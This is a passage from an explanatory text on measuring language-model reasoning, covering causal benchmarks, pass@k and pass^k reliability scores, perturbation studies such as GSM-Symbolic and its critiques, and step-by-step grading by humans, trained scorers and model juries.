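Even a complete list of interventions would not settle the counterfactual questions at the third level of the hierarchy. Bareinboim and colleagues give a simple example. In a trial, half the treated patients recover, and so do half the untreated patients. Perhaps the treatment does nothing, or perhaps it saves everyone who would otherwise have died and kills everyone who would otherwise have lived. No trial of the treatment can distinguish these two possibilities. Yet a patient who took it and died would have died anyway in the first case and survived without it in the second. Two networks could disagree about every such patient and still have equal accuracy under every intervention.

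Benchmark writers avoid this problem by stating the rules of an imaginary world, so that a question about what would have happened has a definite answer. In *Causal Evaluation of Language Models*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) present CaLM, a set of 126,334 questions covering all three levels and causal discovery, the task of working out what causes what. They tested 28 models, including GPT-4, and found lower accuracy on interventions and counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise) than on causal discovery and association. GPT-4 averaged 92% at identifying which factor was responsible for an outcome and 79% at telling cause from effect in pairs of events. As the reasoning grew more complex, every model's accuracy eventually fell almost to zero. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are no guide to current ones.

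*Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024) describes two benchmarks, Corr2Cause and CLadder. Corr2Cause has more than 200,000 items that ask what causal relations follow from a set of stated correlations, and 17 language models scored close to chance on it. CLadder has 10,000 items that Jin and colleagues generated from causal graphs and then put into ordinary language. A newer benchmark, *METER* (2026), has 4,145 short texts, each with one question on causal discovery, one on intervention and one on counterfactuals. Because all three questions are about the same text, a drop in accuracy from one type of question to another can't be due to a harder text.

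A right answer on such a benchmark may still come from memory. "Would lung cancer become rarer if people stopped smoking?" is a question about an intervention, but many texts in a model's training data contain the answer. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) describes a related difficulty with counterfactuals. Training data may contain the factual version of a question, so the model has to notice that the premise has changed and work out what follows.

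Made-up variables remove the remembered answer. The drug example could become a question about "gleb" and "torv":

- Of the people who take gleb, 74% get torv.
- Whether someone takes gleb depends only on chance and on being "marded", which 23.75% of people are.
- Among those who take gleb, torv follows in all the marded and in 1.64% of the rest.
- How many people would get torv if everyone took gleb?

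The answer is 23.75% + 76.25% × 1.64%, or 25%. A model that confuses observing a variable with setting it will answer 74%, and knowledge of the real world won't help it get the right answer.

For similar reasons, Chen, Peng and colleagues wrote about 90% of CaLM's datasets themselves and put some questions in purely symbolic form. On interventions and counterfactuals, the models did better on public datasets than on the new ones. Either memorized answers or easier questions in the public datasets could explain that difference. On causal discovery, the models did slightly better on the new questions.

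A model can learn the pattern of the questions even when the names are made up. Jin reports that extra training on Corr2Cause improved models' scores on similar questions, but the models failed on questions that differed from those in training. Evaluators therefore have to vary the wording and structure of the problems as well as the names.

### Accuracy on the line

Interventions take a lot of work, and ordinary accuracy might be enough to predict which networks will perform best when the data changes. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared a wide range of models on ordinary test data and on data from a different source. Models with higher ordinary accuracy also tended to be more accurate on the shifted data, both across variants of two standard image benchmarks and on satellite and wildlife photographs.

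A strong correlation is useful for choosing between models, but it doesn't mean that accuracy stays high. If one model falls from 90% to 60% and another from 80% to 50%, their ranking stays the same, but both become much less reliable. Miller and colleagues also found weaker correlations on some artificially corrupted images and on a set of tissue samples. Pixelation, under which D'Amour and colleagues' 50 image classifiers differed in accuracy, is a corruption of this sort.

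Models that do better on ordinary data can even do worse on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy training data, together with irrelevant input features, can be enough to make the correlation between the two accuracies negative. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a simple linear classifier must have a large error on shifted data. Ordinary accuracy is a reasonable first guess about performance on shifts like those in Miller's study, but a poor guide when the intervention breaks the correlation that made a model accurate, as the coin toss did in the drug trial.

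### Where the list comes from

The reductionist has to concede that accuracy under interventions depends on which interventions the tester chooses. Richens and Everitt's theorem requires success under interventions on every relevant variable, including hidden ones. With only 20 yes-or-no variables, each of which the tester can leave alone or set to either value, there are 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion, not counting mixtures of interventions, and the tester has to choose among them. Random sampling makes the choice among listed interventions fairer, but someone still has to decide which variables to list, and that decision depends on beliefs about what causes what.

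In a Sudoku or a simulated solar system, the rules fix everything that can change, so an evaluator can list every possible intervention and the reductionist's case is strong. Hospitals and shops have no such rules, so an evaluator can miss an intervention that matters. The pencil forecaster could pass every test except a price cut in March, and an evaluator who had never connected pencil sales with the start of the school year would have no particular reason to try that one.

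## Measuring whether answers survive repetition and change

Interventions are easier to try on a language model than on a shop, because an evaluator can repeat a problem many times and rewrite it with little effort. A robustness test should begin by repeating the question unchanged. If the model's answers vary even then, some will also vary when the evaluator changes a name or a number, and the evaluator may wrongly blame the change.

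### Asking the same question again

The software that runs a language model usually picks each piece of text at random, according to the probabilities that the model assigns. Two runs on the same problem can therefore end in different answers. Evaluators use three scores for repeated runs:

- **pass@1** is the chance that a single run is right, which is the same as accuracy averaged over runs.
- **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of k runs is right.
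- **pass^k** is the chance that all k runs are right.

If each run on a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

The evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate both scores from n runs, of which c were right. The standard method looks at every possible group of k runs among the n and counts the groups that qualify:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

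pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is 0 if b is larger than a. If 8 of 10 runs were right, 70 of the 210 possible groups of four runs contain only right answers, so the estimate of pass^4 is 33%. Raising 8/10 to the fourth power would give 41%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^4 on average. For example, if a model is right 95% of the time and the evaluator runs each problem four times, the shortcut gives 87.0% on average, while the true pass^4 is 81.5%.

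A benchmark's score is the average over its problems, so it also depends on how the failures are spread across them. All three models below have a pass@1 of 95%.

| Success rate per run | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% on every problem | 99.999% | 81.5% |
| 100% on half the problems, 90% on the other half | 99.995% | 82.8% |
| 100% on 95% of the problems, 0% on the rest | 95% | 95% |

The third model is perfectly consistent but always fails on the same problems, so it would be a good choice for someone who knows which problems not to give it. If a user can easily check answers, for instance by running a program's tests, pass@k is more useful because one good run is enough. When nobody checks the answers, pass^k is closer to what the user needs.

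The difference is large for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* covers agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on open-ended assistant tasks and airline customer service. It shows a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to solve a task and doesn't always use the same one. Over 24 months of new models, accuracy climbed steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. This comparison slightly understates the models' progress, because the overall reliability score includes tolerance of technical faults, which was already near its maximum for most of them.

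### Changes that should and should not matter

After repeating a question, the evaluator changes it, and the change determines what a good response is. A simple question might be, "Mark has 12 trees and plants 13 more. How many does he have now?"

| Change | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or names | Priya's garden had 12 trees before she added 13 | 25 |
| Irrelevant fact | Three of the trees are taller than the house | 25 |
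| Numbers | Mark starts with 20 trees | 33 |
| Operation | Mark cuts down 5 of his 12 trees and plants none | 7 |
| Missing fact | Mark plants "some more" trees | The question has no definite answer |

A program that always printed 25 would pass the first two tests, and one that called every question unanswerable would pass the last. A test that uses only one kind of change can therefore reward a model for giving the same answer every time or for never answering.

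Rewording is the mildest of these changes, but current agents differ in how well they handle it. Researchers at Princeton University found that most agents coped well with technical failures, but some were much more sensitive than others to paraphrased instructions.

### Separating the text from the numbers

Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, measured the causal effects of these kinds of change. They split a word problem into its numbers N, the operations O it requires, and the remaining surface text S. The numbers and operations determine the correct result G, and the model produces an answer R. In a sound solver, the numbers affect R only by changing G, and the surface text has no effect on R.

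To measure these effects, the researchers intervene on one part of the problem and compare the model's probabilities for each possible answer before the change (P) and after it (P′). The simplest comparison, δ(P, P′), equals 1 if the most probable answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. Averaging δ over many changes gives three quantities:

TCE(N on R) = E[δ(P, P′)], with new numbers drawn freely

DCE(N → R) = E[δ(P, P′)], with new numbers that leave G the same

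DCE(S → R) = E[δ(P, P′)], with new text that leaves O the same

TCE stands for total causal effect and DCE for direct causal effect. For Mark's trees, changing 12 and 13 to 20 and 13 should move the answer from 25 to 33, so the total effect of the numbers should be close to 1. Changing them to 10 and 15 should leave the answer at 25. If the answer changes, the model is reacting to the particular numbers and not just to their sum, which the direct effect of the numbers measures. Replacing the trees with loaves of bread tests the direct effect of the text. Both direct effects should be 0.

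A model that answers 7 to everything also has direct effects of 0, but its total effect of 0 shows that its answer doesn't change when it should. A total effect of 1 doesn't prove that the model is right, since δ is 1 whenever the answer changes, even if it changes from 25 to 31 when it should change to 33.

Stolfo and colleagues therefore added a second measure based on the probabilities of the old correct result g and the new one g′:

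δ_rcc = ½ · [ (P(g) − P′(g)) / P′(g) + (P′(g′) − P(g′)) / P(g′) ]

Suppose the probability of 25 falls from 0.6 to 0.1 and the probability of 33 rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The two parts are 5 and 4, and δ_rcc is their average, 4.5. A drawback of the measure is that it has no upper limit. If the probability of 25 had fallen to 0.001, the first part would be 599, and one such problem could dominate an average over hundreds of problems.

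The researchers tested 13 GPT models on 437 problem templates with two numbers and 307 with three. Among models not trained to follow instructions, larger ones responded more to changes in the correct result but weren't reliably more robust to changes that should not matter. The largest GPT-3 models, which had this training, were much better at both, though their robustness fell on more complicated problems. These models are now old, but the distinction between wanted and unwanted effects applies to any model.

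The procedure needs some adapting for newer models. Stolfo and colleagues limited answers to whole numbers up to 300 so that they could read the probabilities directly. When a model writes out its reasoning first, the evaluator usually has to sample complete answers, which vary between runs even when the question stays the same. The evaluator can correct for this by subtracting the variation found by repetition. If a model's answer differs between two runs of the same question 6% of the time, and between the original and a reworded version 8% of the time, the rewording accounts for about 2 percentage points.

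### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for most people. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. The questions come in families of four, and the strictest score, family pass^4, requires a model to succeed consistently across repeated runs and closely related questions.

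The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4 (range 80.5% to 92.4%). All five scored 100% on family pass@4, so they could solve something in every family but did not do so every time. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

The single-try scores roughly predict this drop, since four independent tries at 97% would all succeed 88.5% of the time. The result is still useful, because few people who read "97%" would guess that a run of four would fail so often, but it doesn't show a weakness that accuracy missed. Measuring how far robustness scores overlap with accuracy would require data from many models. The results also don't rank the best models with much certainty, because there are only 136 families and chance alone could move each of the top scores by about five or six points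 either way.

The questions are also not a fair sample of easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This makes sense for a test meant to find failures, but the failure rates don't apply to easy questions in general. Chance errors also let in some questions that the models almost always get right. If all five models were right 99% of the time on a question, there would be an 18% chance of at least one error in the 20 tries.

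Finally, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did on text and symbols. A model that misjudges which mugs are steaming may still reason well about what it thinks it saw. The scores on text questions are therefore more relevant to reasoning than the overall score.

### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

The best-known robustness test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, October 2024), and the argument over it shows most of the ways such tests go wrong. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 school maths problems that models may have seen in training. They turned each problem into a template and filled it with new names and numbers 50 times. They then gave the resulting 50 parallel tests, each with 100 questions, to 25 models.

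Scores varied between the parallel tests, by about 15 points for the small model Phi-3.5-mini. Most models also did better on the original questions than on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating solutions from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

The variation between tests is weak evidence for this. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, pointed out that a score on 100 questions varies by chance. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, the standard deviation of its score is

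√( p(1 − p) / 100 )

Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1% on the new questions, which gives a standard deviation of 3.8 points. Chance alone would typically separate the best and worst of 50 such tests by about 17 points, slightly more than the observed gap. Real scores vary a little less than the formula predicts because the model gets some easy questions right nearly every time.

The lower average on new versions is harder to dismiss, but the new versions were also more difficult. One original problem had a total of 62 toys, but its template drew totals from 100 to 500, so it could not have produced the original. Small models make more mistakes when adding larger numbers. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that the larger numbers in this template alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy by 4.5 points, compared with its actual drop of 5.9 across the benchmark. They extrapolated from a single template,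 but later work found that the numbers had shifted upward across the whole dataset.

That later work is by Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. They reran 20 of the open models and fitted a statistical model that compares each new version with its own original:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = aᵢ + b·V + c·L

Here p is the chance of a right answer and aᵢ is the baseline for template i, which is higher for easier problems. V is 1 for a new version and 0 for the original, and L measures how large the numbers are. A negative b means the model does worse on new versions even after allowing for the size of the numbers.

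Without the term for number size, 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. Adding the term made the change insignificant for four of those eight. When the researchers had models write short programs and let a computer do the arithmetic, large numbers no longer had a significant effect, which suggests that the models had struggled with the calculation rather than with choosing a method.

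Ivanova and colleagues had found even fewer significant changes in the original results, with three of the 25 models worse on the new versions and one better. But their analysis could easily have missed a real drop of 5 or 6 points, because a score of 88% on only 100 original questions has a standard error of about 3 points. Długosz and colleagues used a more sensitive method, comparing each version with its own original, but they tested only models with under 30 billion parameters, none of them recent. A fair reading is that some small models of 2024 did worse on new numbers, partly because of arithmetic, and that the data never supported a general claim about language models.

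### Facts that may or may not be irrelevant

One result in the 2024 paper held up under the statistical criticism. Mirzadeh and colleagues also added a detail to each problem that sounded relevant but should not have affected the answer. In their example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190, but two models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, dropped from 94.9% to 63.0%. Ivanova and colleagues tested these results and found that every model did significantly worse with the added detail.

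*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a repeat of this test in March 2026 with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, which did the original work, had not released the questions with added sentences, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. On all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked whether the added sentences were irrelevant and approved only 117 of the questions. On those, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

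Some of the sentences were rejected for good reason. One said that three of a player's baskets had turned out to be worth two points instead of three. This plausibly changes the total, so a model that adjusts its answer is using the new information correctly.

But the check may have removed the distractions that mislead language models, because a model is likely to call a sentence ambiguous when the sentence would have misled it. A second model approved 36% of the sentences instead of 12%, and the two agreed only weakly, although the drop in accuracy was negligible with either selection. With 117 questions, a true drop of two or three points would also be hard to detect. Ambiguity is also a weak explanation for the errors on the kiwi question, since smaller kiwis still count toward the total. The rerun does show that newer models handle clearly irrelevant facts in school maths problems, but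 working out how much of the 2024 drop came from ambiguous sentences would require the original questions.

Irrelevant passages do more damage in harder problems. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer. Each problem had two versions, with and without an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long. Akimitsu asked for an explanation in half the prompts and ran all four combinations five times on 38 models, producing 45,402 scored answers.

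Adding an irrelevant passage to the problems lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 49.1% when the prompt asked for an explanation, and from 55.2% to 43.6% when it didn't. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with the passage, and models that reason at length before answering lost about as much accuracy as the others. On average, the models also rated the problems as easier when the passage was included.

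Repeating the questions would not have revealed any of this. Akimitsu measured consistency as (5 − a)/5, where a is the number of times the answer changed over the five runs. Consistency was 0.878 without the irrelevant passage and 0.869 with it, because the models mostly gave the same wrong answer each time. The scale also inflates consistency, since five answers can change at most four times and a model that never repeated an answer would still score 0.2. Akimitsu also set the randomness of the models' output to its minimum, so the models may be less consistent in ordinary use.

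A 12-point loss on these problems is compatible with almost no loss on school maths. The models solved fewer than 60% of the economics problems even without a distraction, so many of their correct answers may have been close calls. Ambiguity in the passages could also contribute. Akimitsu keeps the problems private to stop models from training on them, so researchers have to request them to check whether every passage is irrelevant. The design also has no version with neutral filler of the same length, so it can't separate the effect of a misleading passage from that of a longer question.

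### Problems without an answer

If a change removes the answer altogether, the model should point out the flaw. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Soohak*, collected hard maths problems from mathematicians and rejected some that contradicted themselves, left out an assumption or had more than one answer. They kept 99 of the rejected problems as a separate test. A response counts as correct only if it says that the problem is flawed as written. Definite answers count as wrong, as do refusals that don't address the mathematics.

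The best model, GLM-5, succeeded in 49.5% of attempts, with three attempts per problem. GPT-5 succeeded in 43.1%, Claude Opus 4.5 in 26.6% and one version of Qwen3 in only 2.7%. GLM-5 noticed the flaw at least once in three attempts on 73.7% of the problems, so it often spotted a flaw in one run and missed it in another. Son and colleagues write that no model exceeds 50%, which is true of the average across attempts but not of this at-least-once rate. These models date from early 2026 or before, and their successors may do better.

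Skill at solving sound problems did not reliably predict performance on the flawed ones. On the 340 sound problems in the main set, GLM-5 scored only 9.6%, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 30.4%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 41.4% on the flawed problems. More reasoning effort raised another model's pass@3 on the sound problems from 18.5% to 26.5%, but its score on the flawed ones fell from 60.6% to 52.5%. The drop was eight problems out of 99, so it may be due to chance.

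The two sets need to be read together, but the flawed problems aren't altered versions of the sound ones, so a low score on the flawed set could reflect unfamiliar mathematics as well as a failure to notice flaws. A cleaner test would delete one necessary assumption from a sound problem and give the model both versions. Son and colleagues also estimate that up to 5% of the problems in the main set may contain real errors, and a model that correctly objected to one of those would lose a point.

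### Fragility that comes from the scoring

Some evaluators measure robustness by testing only the problems that a model first solved correctly and reporting how many it still solves after a change. This method can show a drop in accuracy even when the change has no effect. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt, changed or not. It solves about 80 on the first run. It then solves about 64 of the changed versions of those 80, so its accuracy seems to have fallen from 100% to 80%. It would also solve about 16 of the 20 problems that it first got wrong, but the evaluator doesn't retest those.

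Testing all 100 problems in both versions avoids the error. An evaluator who wants to keep the selection can instead rerun the 80 original questions. In this example the model would again solve about 64, which shows that the changes did not lower its score.

Evaluators can also introduce errors when they extract answers from responses. In the GSM-Symbolic tests, a program looked for a set phrase followed by a number and, if it didn't find one, took the last number in the response. If a model writes "Mark now has 25 trees, up from 12", the program records 12. These errors distort a comparison most when one version of a question produces more of them than the other. Długosz and colleagues found that the accuracy of Llama 3 8B fell sharply when they reworded the worked examples in the prompt, and that many of its responses were empty. A score alone doesn't show whether a model reasoned badly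 in the new format or failed to produce an answer, so someone has to read a sample of the failures from each version.

Using a second grader also helps detect grading errors. In the economics study, another model regraded 2,750 responses and agreed with the first grader on 97.6% of them, so grading errors are unlikely to explain a 12-point drop. Nearly all of the agents' safety and predictability scores improved when Princeton University used a set of tasks with the grading errors removed.

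Fifty versions of one template provide less evidence than 50 independent problems, because a model that handles the template wrongly will probably fail on most of them. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* therefore calculates its margins of error by resampling whole templates. It repeatedly draws 100 templates at random from the 100 available, allowing repeats, and records how much the score changes. Treating all 1,000 questions as independent would usually have made the margins too narrow.

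A few runs per problem can be enough to estimate a model's average over a large benchmark, but they give only a rough estimate of its success rate on any single problem. If a model gets one problem right five times out of five, its true success rate could still be as low as 55%, since a model with that rate would get five in a row about 5% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is at least 99%, an evaluator would need 299 correct runs in a row.

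## Checking whether the steps are valid

Repeating and altering a problem shows how a model's answers vary, but not whether the steps behind them are valid. Students and others who rely on those steps need someone to grade each one.

### Marking the first false step

The grader first has to split the solution into steps. Many researchers start a new step at every blank line, but Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, point out that this can cut a calculation or a piece of code in half. They split only at blank lines that follow the end of a sentence. A language model could place the boundaries instead, but it might place them differently each time or alter the text. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, avoided having to split solutions by asking the models they tested to number their steps and put one operation in each.

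The grader also needs a definition of an error. Yeadon and colleagues mark the earliest step that makes a false claim about the problem, about the relevant physics or mathematics, or about the solution's own earlier steps. They have rules for the doubtful cases:

- Trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, but a false claim made while trying it is.
- A false claim counts even if the solution later corrects it or never uses it.
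- Leaving out a derivation is not an error unless it leads to a false claim.

Suppose step 2 of a solution uses a height of 2R for a falling body when the height given in the problem is R, and a separate mistake in step 7 determines the final number. The first error is the one in step 2. Deciding which mistake mattered more would require a second, less reliable judgment.

The rule about derivations makes this test more lenient than step validity, which also requires each step to follow from what came before. By this test, a solution to the pencil problem that consisted only of "the price is £8" would contain no errors.

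### Errors that the conclusion rests on

A false step in a solution with the right answer may or may not matter to the argument. Here are two ways to price 12 pencils at £2 for 3:

- "One pencil costs 60p. Twelve pencils make four groups of three, and four groups at £2 each cost £8."
- "The price is the number of pencils, minus 6, plus 2. That makes £8."

Both solutions begin with the false claim that one pencil costs 60p, when it costs about 67p. A grader can tell them apart by correcting the claim, carrying the correction through the later steps, and checking whether the argument still reaches the answer. The first solution still reaches £8 because nothing else in it depends on the 60p figure, while the second no longer has any steps that lead there.

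Yeadon and colleagues applied a similar distinction to 237 solutions of 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions in many subjects. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution per question. The final answer was right in 154 solutions, and 24 of those (16%) contained a false step.

| Role of the error | Solutions |
|---|---|
| In an exploratory line, or repaired before the end | 8 |
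| A side claim that the answer didn't need | 7 |
| A slip in calculation or algebra that didn't change the answer | 7 |
| A failure in the argument for the answer | 2 |

In one of the harmless slips, the same wrong factor appeared in two places and cancelled out. One of the two serious failures came from a question about whether muting a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model argued that the amplitude, a different quantity, goes down, but the frequency goes down too. The other serious failure came from a question about how many values of a certain kind lie below 14. The model used a false principle to conclude that two of the values were identical, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85. This case is borderline between serious and harmless, because the model's count is still right after the values are corrected.

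When these models got the answer right, their argument was nearly always sound, which supports treating accuracy as a fair guide to reasoning. But with two failures in 154, the true failure rate could be as high as about 5%. The people labeling errors also knew the right answers, which may have made subtle errors harder to notice. The researchers had also removed multiple-choice and simple recall questions, where a model can more easily be right without an argument.

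### How well people agree

Six annotators graded 18 solutions in a pilot for the physics study. Pairs of annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 85.9% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They agreed on the first false step only 43.4% of the time, or 64.3% if a difference of one step counts as agreement. The annotators also rated each solution's coherence, but 92.2% of the ratings were the same, so the researchers dropped that question.

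Some of this agreement is due to chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the full set, 107 of the 237 solutions (45%) contained an error. If the same share of the pilot's solutions did, two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time, and 85.9% agreement would give a κ of about 0.72.

Annotators agreed somewhat more in *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), a benchmark of questions that a model must answer from a supplied text. They judged whether the text supported each step and reached a κ of 0.82. Comparing a step with a passage is probably easier than checking graduate-level physics.

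Yeadon and colleagues produced their final physics labels by combining human annotations of 174 solutions with labels for all 237 solutions from a debate between two language models. The lead author settled disagreements between the two sources without seeing which source had proposed which label. When both sources named a step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% by chance. A grader that disagrees with such labels about the exact step is therefore not always wrong.

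### Trained step scorers

A process reward model is a language model trained further to score the steps of a solution. Developers use one to pick the best of several solutions, or to reward another model for good steps during training. The scorer learns from solutions with labeled steps. For PRM800K, a widely used set, people labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by GPT-4. Math-Shepherd, a larger set, has automatic labels based on whether attempts to finish the solution from a given step reach the right answer. This is cheaper, but a false step can get a good label if those attempts still reach the right answer.

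Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, used PRM800K to train a scorer called ReasonEval. For each step i it outputs three probabilities that add up to 1: that the step is correct and useful (p⁺), correct but no help (p⁰), or wrong (p⁻). The scores are

validityᵢ = p⁺ᵢ + p⁰ᵢ

redundancyᵢ = p⁰ᵢ

A whole solution gets the lowest validity and the highest redundancy of any of its steps. Suppose ReasonEval gives three steps these probabilities:

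| Step | p⁺ | p⁰ | p⁻ | Validity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The solution's validity is 0.60 and its redundancy is 0.80. Averaging the steps' validity instead of taking the minimum would give 0.84, which would make the doubtful third step harder to notice. But taking the minimum penalizes long solutions. If a scorer wrongly rejects 1% of valid steps, independently of each other, it will reject about 10% of flawless solutions with 10 steps and 63% of those with 100.

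Xia and colleagues tested the scorers on 159 solutions that all had the right answer, 83 of them with a wrong step, so a scorer could not succeed by judging the answer. The best version of ReasonEval gave a flawed solution a lower validity score than a sound one in 90.8% of possible pairs. With the same small base model, training on PRM800K gave 85.1% and training on Math-Shepherd gave 77.3%. Redundancy was much harder to detect. No version got above 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) suggests this is because annotators find it harder to define a necessary step consistently than a correct one. Ordinary process reward models often give good scores to steps that are valid but unnecessary.

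The researchers then used ReasonEval to estimate how often ten older maths models reached a right answer through at least one wrong step. The rates ranged from 16.5% to 40.6%. One model solved 31.0% of the problems and another only 18.7%, yet their rates were almost the same, at 16.7% and 16.5%. Higher accuracy did not come with a lower rate here, although the better model presumably also solved harder problems, which offer more chances to make a mistake. Human checks of two other models gave rates within about 3 percentage points of the estimates, but this is weaker support than it seems because the researchers had used the same checks to choose ReasonEval's cutoff.

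Training a model only for right answers can make its steps worse. When Pham and colleagues did this with a small model, its answers improved, but the share of steps that the text supported fell from 67.7% to 63.6%. Adding a reward for supported steps raised that share to 74.6% and improved the answers further. A larger model showed the same pattern more weakly, while a third improved slightly in both answers and supported steps without the extra reward. The gains in supported steps, unlike the gains in answers, are partly circular, because one of the models that judged the steps had also helped label the training data for the scorer used in the reward.

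### General language models as graders

A general language model can grade steps without special training. Wang and colleagues compared several on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to advanced competition problems in which people had labeled every step. The score is the balanced F1,

balanced F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the share of false steps that the grader flags and b is the share of valid steps that it leaves alone. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5. The strongest process reward models that the benchmark's makers had tested scored between 35 and 60. Claude Opus 4.6 was usually right when it flagged a step, but it found only 62.5% of the false ones.

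Wang and colleagues improved on single graders by using a jury, in which several models grade the solution independently and then debate their findings. A jury of three copies of gpt-oss-120b, a freely downloadable model, scored 82.3, while the best single copy scored about 69. Running the jury on the whole benchmark cost $12.35, compared with $79.13 for one pass by Claude Opus 4.6.

Most of the gain came from pooling the jurors' findings rather than from the debate. Flagging every step that any juror had flagged worked better than debate for two of the six juries tested. Majority voting did much worse because jurors, like the physicists, often disagreed about exactly which step to flag. On DeltaBench, a benchmark of long reasoning traces in several subjects, the same jury scored only 61.5.

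### What happens when the grader knows the answer

Benchmarks usually come with reference answers, and Yeadon and colleagues tested whether showing these answers to a grader helps it check the reasoning. They had eight language models, ranging from Qwen3 32B to Claude Fable 5, grade the 237 physics solutions without the reference answer and then with it. In the second prompt, they told the models that the answer was known to be correct and that a solution can reach it and still contain a false step.

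The main score was balanced accuracy, the average of two rates:

sensitivity = flawed solutions flagged / all flawed solutions

specificity = sound solutions passed / all sound solutions

A grader can't get a high balanced accuracy by flagging every solution. DeepSeek V4 Flash caught 97.2% of the flawed solutions because it flagged 94.5% of all solutions, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.525, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

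| Average over eight graders | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.619 | 0.836 |
| Specificity | 0.655 | 0.757 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.796 |
| Balanced accuracy, right-answer solutions only | 0.586 | 0.597 |
| Flawed solutions in which the grader named the first false step | 0.261 | 0.379 |

The rise from 0.637 to 0.796 looks like a large improvement in checking. But consider a program that never reads the steps and flags a solution only when its final answer differs from the reference. Of the 107 flawed solutions, 83 have a wrong answer, so the program flags those and misses the other 24. All 130 sound solutions have the right answer, so it passes every one:

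sensitivity = 83/107 = 0.776

specificity = 130/130 = 1

balanced accuracy = (0.776 + 1) / 2 = 0.888

The program scores higher than the average of the graders that were given the answer, and higher than the best grader that wasn't (Claude Fable 5, at 0.844). On the 154 solutions with right answers, it flags none of the flawed ones and accepts all the valid ones (sensitivity 0, specificity 1), so it scores 0.5. Its overall score depends on how many of the flawed solutions end in the right answer. If half of them had, it would have scored 0.75.

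The language models' gains followed the same pattern. When given the answer, they caught 29.9 percentage points more of the flawed solutions that reached a wrong answer. For flawed solutions that reached the right answer, the change was −8.3 points (95% confidence interval −19.6 to +3.0). There were only 24 such solutions, but the interval suggests that a useful improvement is unlikely.

These comparisons involve different solutions, so Yeadon and colleagues also ran an experiment with seven of the graders in which they kept each solution fixed and changed the answer that the prompt described as correct. For 82 solutions that reached a wrong answer, they gave the graders that wrong answer as the reference. The graders flagged these solutions at a rate 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 38.9 points lower than with no answer. In 177 cases, a grader given no answer found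 the exact first false step. Graders passed the solution in 98 of those cases when given the matching wrong answer, compared with two when given the true answer.

The researchers also took 50 sound solutions and supplied another model's wrong answer as the reference. The share flagged rose by 58.0 percentage points, and in 82.9% of the newly flagged cases the grader marked a step in the middle of the solution as wrong, rather than the conclusion. Even a strong grader, Claude Fable 5, flagged 83.3% of the wrong-answer solutions with no reference but only 19.2% when the reference gave the same wrong answer.

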